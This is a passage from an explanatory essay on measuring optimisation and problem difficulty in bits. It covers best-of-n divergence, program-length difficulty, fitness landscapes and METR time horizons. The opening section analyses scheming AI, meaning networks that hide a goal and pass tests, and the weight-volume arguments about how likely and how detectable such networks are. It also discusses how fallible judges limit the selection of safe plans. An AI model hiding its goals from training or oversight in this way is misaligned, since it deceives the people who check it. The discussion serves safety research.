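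Counting weight settings rather than goals makes the number of possible goals much less important. Suppose a million goals would make a network scheme and one would make it honest. If each scheming goal requires fixing 30 more bits of the weights than the honest goal does, it takes up about a billionth of the honest goal's volume in weight space, and all million together take up about a thousandth. If each requires only ten more bits, together they take up about a thousand times the honest goal's volume. The argument therefore depends on the number of extra bits, which nobody has measured for scheming.

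Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates can eventually help to detect scheming, and one of their experiments is a small step towards this. They trained an image classifier to fit its training examples while failing on a separate "poison" set. By the end of training it took up less volume than a normal network, even when they measured volume using its behaviour on other images, so the hidden fault took extra bits to specify. However, they trained the network to fail on particular images, which may take far more bits than having a different goal.

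The success of ordinary training is weaker evidence against scheming than Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1 per cent suggests. An overfitted network does badly on new test examples, but a competent schemer would do well on them, so good test results don't show whether training found a schemer. Even a reliable comparison of volumes could mislead, because Peleg and Hein found that volume alone does not determine which solutions SGD finds.

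### How many bits does a safe plan need?

Commenters on Less Wrong have used similar counts to argue about choosing a safe plan from those an AI might propose. One asked why it should matter whether good plans make up 1 per cent of the total (about 7 bits) or 0.00000001 per cent (about 33 bits), which did not seem to him fundamentally different. He argued that anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones can train a model to imitate those judgements, then use it to guide a search. He thought the real number was probably between 1,000 and 100,000 bits, but he would be surprised if people could manage 100 bits and then meet a fundamental obstacle.

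A sceptic replied that someone who needed ten hours to judge a plan would work for about 100,000 years before approving a single one. (The sceptic assumed one good plan in 10⁸. At 33 bits it is one in 10¹⁰, which would take about 11 million years.)

The first commenter answered that this assumes all bad plans look equally bad. If people can say which of two bad plans is better, their judgements can guide the search. He cited 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of short clips. Almost no random movements are backflips, but some are more like one than others. He said the sceptic's reasoning would imply that machine learning in general is impossible.

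The sceptic said they had never claimed this about every problem. Some problems, such as reversing a hash function, stay hard even though anyone can check an answer. People can easily recognise a car accident, but building a car that never has one is still hard. The first commenter then narrowed his claim to most problems people meet in machine learning.

He was right that the number of bits is not itself the obstacle, because training Pythia 31M supplied far more than 100,000. But training could calculate a slope for every weight with little computation. Whether plans are like this depends on how much people can learn by comparing bad ones, and on how long each comparison takes. If each comparison took ten hours and yielded one bit, 1,000 bits would take one person 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. 100,000 bits would take 500 person-years, which a large organisation could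 still manage. If the judges learned almost nothing from most comparisons, it would take far longer.

Another commenter pointed out that judges make mistakes. Suppose there are 10⁵⁰ harmful plans for every good one and the judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. The approved plans would still include 10⁴⁴ harmful ones for every good one. Such a judge supplies at most about 20 bits of selection, however long the search runs. The first commenter replied that people can check a plan in several ways. Two such judges would together supply 40 bits if their mistakes were independent, but the other commenter doubted that they would be. If both judges tended to make the same mistakes, the second would add almost nothing.

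## Measures that replace or repair the count

People who accept that the count ignores effort have tried several repairs. Some add computing time to the formula, some change the probabilities used to measure how small the target is, and some replace the formula with timings of actual solvers. Several are useful, but none reliably forecasts how much effort an arbitrary new problem will take.

### Dividing by resources

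Yudkowsky's own correction was to divide bits of optimisation by the resources a mind uses:

efficiency = bits of optimisation / resources used

In October 2008 he considered two imaginary minds with the same goal. One achieves 40 bits with a trillion arithmetic operations, and the other 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second was probably much better designed.

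A comparison with random sampling supports him. If each try takes one operation, a random sampler needs about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) tries on average to hit a 40-bit target, so the first mind may be no better than random sampling. For an 80-bit target, the sampler would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ tries, 600 billion times as many as the second mind's operations. The ratio doesn't reflect this difference because bits are logarithmic and operations are not. A random sampler gets 10 bits from about a thousand tries and 20 bits from about a million, so its bits per try fall 500-fold although its method hasn't changed.

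It makes more sense to subtract the logarithm of the number of tries from the bits. The result measures how far a search improves on random sampling, and is about 0.1 for the first mind and about 39 for the second. On the 20-switch panel, a searcher who uses the dial and takes 21 tries scores 15.6, while the best search without a dial scores 1. This version still depends on where someone draws the boundary of the search space, which was Tyler's complaint about the original.

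When the economist Robin Hanson suggested that economists' measures of productivity might help, Yudkowsky admitted that dividing by total resources was "handwaving", meant to make people pay attention to resources. One difficulty is that processor time can't be added to memory without an exchange rate. Market prices provide one, but the measure then relies on the judgement of the people who set the prices, and it can't be used to work out how intelligent the whole economy is. Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it achieves more with the same resources.

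The ratio also gives strange results when the minds work on different problems. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compared subtraction (finding the y that makes x + y = z, given x and z) with SAT (finding variable values that satisfy a logical formula). A random guess can have the same chance of success in both, so the count can give a pocket calculator the same score as a program that can solve any SAT formula. Dividing by resources makes this worse. A calculator finds a 100-bit number in a few hundred steps, while a good SAT solver may need billions to find the only solution of a hard formula with 100 variables, so the calculator would get millions of times as many bits per step.

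### Program length plus running time

Alpcan and colleagues measure the difficulty of the problem instead of the achievement of the solver. Their formula is

difficulty = the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p),

where p is any program that solves the problem, ℓ(p) is its length in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes.

A program must also print a proof of its answer that a computer can check reasonably quickly. Without this rule, every problem with a short answer would count as easy. For the earlier task of finding where 3x² + x is largest, the program "print 1" gives the right answer, but whoever wrote it had already solved the problem. A full solution adds about ten lines of calculus to prove it.

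The formula treats adding one bit to the program the same as doubling the running time. Alpcan and colleagues justify this by comparing two ways to find one candidate among N. A program can try them all, which takes about N steps and adds about log₂ N to the difficulty, or it can contain the answer, which takes about log₂ N bits for a typical candidate. Another justification is that someone with no idea how to solve the problem could try programs at random. They would need about 2^ℓ tries to find a particular program of ℓ bits. Running each program they try for t steps would take about 2^ℓ × t steps in total, and the base-2 logarithm of that is ℓ + log₂ t.

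The size of the search space gives an upper bound on this difficulty. The same short program can search any list of candidates exhaustively, so its length is a constant. If listing the candidates takes C steps, the running time is roughly proportional to N + C, and therefore

difficulty ≤ k + log₂(N + C),

where k is a constant that covers the program's length. It is only an upper bound because some other program may do better.

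For Ord's alternating file, the bound is about 10 million bits. The line of Python that prints the file is 152 bits long, and writing the digits takes perhaps 30 million steps, which adds 25 bits. Even if the proof adds another thousand bits, the total is about a ten-thousandth of the bound. (This use of the measure is informal, because Alpcan and colleagues define it for functions of ordinary numbers.)

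Ord's travelling salesman file would hold a route through about half a million cities. The fastest known method guaranteed to find the shortest route for any table of distances takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, so the difficulty is at most about 500,000 bits. This is a twentieth of the bound from the search space, but hundreds of times the figure for the alternating file. So the measure seems to distinguish two problems with the same N and K.

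Nobody has proved that the route needs anything like 500,000 bits. Alpcan and colleagues prove a lower bound on difficulty, because a checker must at least read the problem. But the bound grows only with the logarithm of the length of the problem statement, so even for a statement of a billion bits it guarantees no more than 30 bits of difficulty.

The better-known measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints a given output, and no algorithm can compute it for every output. Including running time makes the measure computable in principle. A computer can run every program whose length plus the logarithm of its running time is within a limit, raise the limit by one bit, and repeat until some program prints an answer with a valid proof. But this procedure has to solve the problem to measure its difficulty, and a difficulty of D bits takes at least about 2^D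 steps, which is far beyond any computer at 200 bits. Alpcan and colleagues leave practical ways of estimating the difficulty as an open question.

The constant k also makes the measure useless for small problems. It depends on the programming language and may be hundreds of bits, enough to hide the difference between a panel with 20 switches and one with 30.

Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, applies program length to tasks in which an agent acts repeatedly and collects rewards. He starts from the maxim that a task is easy if many simple policies, or rules for choosing actions, do well. A large maze has an astronomical number of possible paths and only a few lead out, so counting paths makes it look hard. But the very short policy "keep your left hand on the wall" works in any maze whose walls all connect to the outside. Hernández-Orallo describes the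 common practice of grading mazes by size as informal and specific to one kind of task. His alternative requires running a large number of policies, and he tested it in very small artificial worlds.

### The searcher's own odds

A count can predict the average number of attempts exactly if it weights candidates by the searcher's own sampling distribution instead of a uniform one. If the searcher's attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the average number of attempts is 1/p, and log₂(1/p) is the size of the target in bits under that distribution. Uniform sampling is the special case p = K/N.

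In the logic-grid test ZebraLogic, puzzles with between a million and ten billion candidates measure 20 to 33 bits by plain counting. The reasoning model o1 solved 78 per cent of them, which corresponds to 0.4 bits, and Llama 3.1 405B solved 1.5 per cent, which corresponds to 6 bits. Both models were given the same puzzles, so the success rate p depends on the searcher as well as the problem.

As with random tries, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p were the same for every puzzle, GPT-4o, which solved 2.5 per cent of these puzzles in one attempt, would solve 96 per cent of them in at least one of 128 attempts. It solved only 49 per cent, probably because p varies from puzzle to puzzle. If GPT-4o had a 5 per cent chance on half of the puzzles and no chance on the rest, it would average 2.5 per cent on one attempt and reach 50 per cent with 128.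 The average p would suggest that each puzzle takes about 40 attempts on average, but half would take 20 and the rest would never be solved. A forecast therefore requires a separate p for each problem.

Estimating p by sampling takes about as much computation as the search. After 3,000 failures in a row, one can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that p is below about one in a thousand. For a language model, a known acceptable answer gives a lower bound on p with less computation. Multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token gives the chance that it would write that answer. If the answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, the chance is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The true value of p may be much higher, because other acceptable answers may be much more likely.

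The formula also assumes that attempts don't influence each other. A searcher that flips one switch at a time and watches the dial improves its odds with each try, so its chance of success on the first try is a very poor predictor of how long the search will take.

### Choosing the best of n

Answers often have grades instead of just passing or failing. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n answers from a language model, scores them with a reward function and keeps the highest. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far this moves the model from its normal behaviour. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under best-of-n to its probability in a single draw, averaged over the answers that best-of-n gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

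Many papers stated that this divergence equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound.

The formula comes from ranking each answer by u, the share of the model's answers that score lower. In a single draw, every u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The best of n draws is n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as a single draw to have a rank near u. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over best-of-n answers, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

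This reasoning works if each answer is so rare that the model almost never repeats one. It fails in an example from Beirami and colleagues, in which a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and 1 is better. Best-of-n gives a 1 with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is the repeated-sampling formula with p = 1/2. As n grows, this probability approaches 1, so the KL divergence from the original model can't exceed ln 2, or 1 bit. At n = 1,000, the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n puts the divergence at 8.5 bits.

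The table compares this limit with the average bits of optimisation given by Yudkowsky's formula when the base is the model's own distribution and answers never repeat.

| Draws (n) | Limit on the divergence | Average bits of optimisation | Highest chance of beating a single draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1.4 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.9 bits | 3.0 | 80% |
| 16 | 2.6 bits | 4.9 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 8.5 bits | 10.8 | 99.9% |

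The first row shows a fault in Yudkowsky's measure. A single random draw involves no selection, but it scores 1.4 bits on average because the measure counts luck as optimisation. The divergence corrects this by comparing whole distributions instead of single outcomes.

Neither measure determines how much computation a search needs. If the program samples complete answers and n is large, each extra bit of divergence takes twice as many draws. But Beirami and colleagues cite a blockwise version that chooses the best continuation after each section of an answer, and generally does about as well with a tenth as many draws. The scores for each section let the searcher settle one part at a time, as the clicks of Simon's safe do. Developers can also train a new model to imitate the best-of-n answers. It then gives similar answers in a single draw, so the same divergence may take a thousand draws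 per answer, or one draw per answer plus the training.

### Scoring the outcome

Other proposals, like Yudkowsky's, measure outcomes rather than effort. They attempt to define what the outcome should be compared with and how much better it is. Stuart Armstrong asked in *How to measure optimisation power* whether an agreed definition existed, and later examined Yudkowsky's in detail. He pointed out that the comparison with a world without the optimiser is unclear. If a robot tidies a room, the actual world contains both a tidy room and a robot. To estimate how likely that outcome was without the robot, someone has to decide which differences between the two worlds to ignore.

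Armstrong also showed that rankings don't capture the value of gambles. If eight equally likely outcomes have utilities from 0 to 7, the second best scores 2 bits. An even chance of the best outcome (3 bits) or the fourth best (1 bit) also averages 2 bits. If the utility of the best outcome rises from 7 to ten trillion, the gamble becomes vastly more attractive than the second-best outcome, but both still score 2 bits because the ranking hasn't changed.

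Alex Altair, in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), accepts rankings and measures the change between two states. He calls Yudkowsky's quantity the absolute optimisation of a state, and defines

relative optimisation = bits of the later state − bits of the earlier state.

Suppose three coins lie on a table and more heads are better. Getting three heads has probability 1/8, worth 3 bits, and getting two or more has probability 1/2, worth 1 bit. Turning the last coin from tails to heads is worth the difference, 2 bits. Someone who finds all three heads up and does nothing scores zero, so this version gives no credit for a lucky start.

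The result still depends on the chosen probabilities. Altair imagines space probes that land all over a foggy planet and roll to the bottom of a crater. This would surprise someone who expects each probe to stay where it lands, but not someone who knows about the crater. He accepts that there isn't always an objective way to choose the probabilities, and that the more one assumes about a system, the less optimisation one finds in it.

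*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, uses the probabilities that would apply if nobody acted. One example in the comments is a room that has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without a robot's help. A robot that tidies it scores 11 bits. If the owner had put the chance at one in a million, the same robot doing the same job would score 20 bits. Another commenter imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the scores differ enormously.

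MacDermott and Oldenziel also wanted the score to reflect how good an outcome is as well as its rank. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so adding 90 to all of them, or doubling them, shouldn't change the score. This rules out several simple formulas. One, adapted from an early suggestion by Altair, divides the gain in expected utility by its starting level. A rise from 10 to 20 scores 1, but adding 90 to every utility turns the same change into a rise from 100 to 110, which scores 0.1. John Wentworth's method of turning utilities into probabilities depends on the choice of unit, because doubling every utility doubles the difference in bits between two actions.

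They then tried measuring each utility from the worst possible outcome. Their formula finds the share of the default expected utility, above that minimum, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and takes minus its logarithm. In the example with utilities from 0 to 7, the second-best outcome has a share of (6 + 7)/28 and scores 1.1 bits. But if someone adds an outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening, the score rises to 2.0 bits. (MacDermott and Oldenziel write that such an addition can push the score as low as one likes. By their formula it moves the score towards the plain count instead, but the objection stands, since an impossible outcome shouldn't matter.)

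Three months later they proved that any measure meeting six reasonable conditions is just expected utility with a new zero and a new unit, so it adds nothing to the utilities themselves. The conditions are that the score changes smoothly, does not depend on the zero of the utility scale, does not depend on its unit, is zero when expected utility stays the same, rises whenever expected utility rises, and averages over gambles in the ordinary way.

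Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the condition about gambles. His measure is the smallest KL divergence between the default distribution and any distribution at least as good as the one achieved, so disturbing the world more than necessary doesn't raise an action's score. If a room has an even chance of being tidy by default, an action that raises the chance to 75 per cent scores 0.2 bits, one that raises it to 99 per cent scores 2.3 bits, and one that makes it certain scores infinity. In Beirami and colleagues' two-answer model, the same change from an even chance to certainty scores only 1 bit because they take the divergence in the other direction.

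A commenter questioned the whole approach by comparing a dull job with a robbery. If the job pays more, it scores higher on a measure that rises with expected utility, although robbing someone and getting away with it may be much harder. The reply was that one may want to give credit only for useful optimisation. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes the measure reflect difficulty even less.

### Why no quick formula can work for every problem

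Since the 1980s, researchers who study search programs have proposed many measures that account for how scores are arranged. *A survey of techniques for characterising fitness landscapes* (Malan and Engelbrecht, 2013) found that when someone proposes a general measure of hardness, others usually publish counterexamples. Some researchers have supplied counterexamples to their own measures.

The density of states technique records how often each score occurs. It therefore gives K for every possible standard of "good enough", but it doesn't show where the good candidates are. The number of local peaks is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Peaks trap hill-climbers, but a problem with a single peak can be hard if the path to it is very long, and Malan and Engelbrecht cite a problem with the maximum possible number of peaks that is easy for a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates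 candidates. Measures of how much scores mislead a search have similar exceptions.

Jun He, Colin Reeves, Carsten Witt and Xin Yao proved in 2007 that no polynomial-time measure can predict difficulty correctly for all problems, unless P = NP or fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. The result covers approximate predictions as well as exact ones.

A small example shows why such a measure would be too powerful. Suppose we add 50 on/off switches to a SAT formula with 50 variables. A setting of the variables and switches scores 1 if it satisfies the formula and has every switch on, and 0 otherwise. The task is to find a setting with the highest possible score. If the formula has a solution, at most one setting in 2⁵⁰ scores 1, so random sampling needs at least 10¹⁵ tries on average. If it has no solution, every setting scores 0, so the first try is optimal. A measure that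 could quickly tell these two levels of difficulty apart on every problem of this kind, whatever its size, would also quickly reveal whether any SAT formula has a solution.

The theorem allows measures that are quick but sometimes wrong, measures that work only for one family of problems, and measures that are accurate but slow. An example of the last kind is the simulated walk that predicted tabu search's running time but required finding all the optimal schedules first.

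Malan and Engelbrecht recommend measuring several characteristics of a problem and using them to choose an algorithm, instead of looking for one number. Like Yudkowsky in 2008, they stress that the landscape depends partly on the searcher. A program that flips two switches at a time searches a different landscape from one that flips one at a time, even on the same panel.

### Timing solvers and people

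The remaining option is to run solvers on a sample of problems and record how much computation they use. This accounts for any structure the solvers can use, even if no one has identified it. The results apply only to the solvers tested and reveal little about problems that none of them can finish.

Psychologists have long graded test questions in this way. In item response theory, which Hernández-Orallo describes, the chance that a person of ability θ answers a question correctly is

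c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly, a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak candidates, and b is its difficulty. On a multiple-choice question with four options, c is 0.25, and a candidate whose ability equals b has a 62.5 per cent chance of answering correctly. Testers usually estimate b from earlier candidates' answers, with no theory of what makes the question hard, so the estimate can change if they test a different population.

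METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time instead. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. For each model it fits a curve of the same general shape, with the logarithm of human time in place of b. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the human task time at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. If a model has a horizon of two hours and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, it would complete about 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

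Measuring difficulty by the time a person needs puts Ord's first two problems in the order he expected. A programmer can produce the alternating file in under a minute, while a composer needs much longer to write a minute of pleasant music. Human time can also be used to compare tasks that have no common search space, such as fixing a bug and analysing data.

But it measures difficulty for people. A program that represents the monsters-and-globes puzzle as the same 27 positions as the Tower of Hanoi would not be slowed by the difference that slowed people down. Adding a million numbers would take a person weeks and a computer a fraction of a second. Hernández-Orallo warns that human-centred measures can mislead when the subject is a machine, because many tasks that are hard for one are easy for the other. Two tasks that each take people an hour may therefore differ greatly in difficulty for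 the same model.

The method also runs out of long enough tasks as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added more tasks and said further changes would follow. By May 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task set.

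Timing five people on a month-long task takes five months of skilled work to add a single point to the curve, and some of them may give up. For a task that nobody has finished, such as finding a 128-bit key by trial, there is no human time to record.
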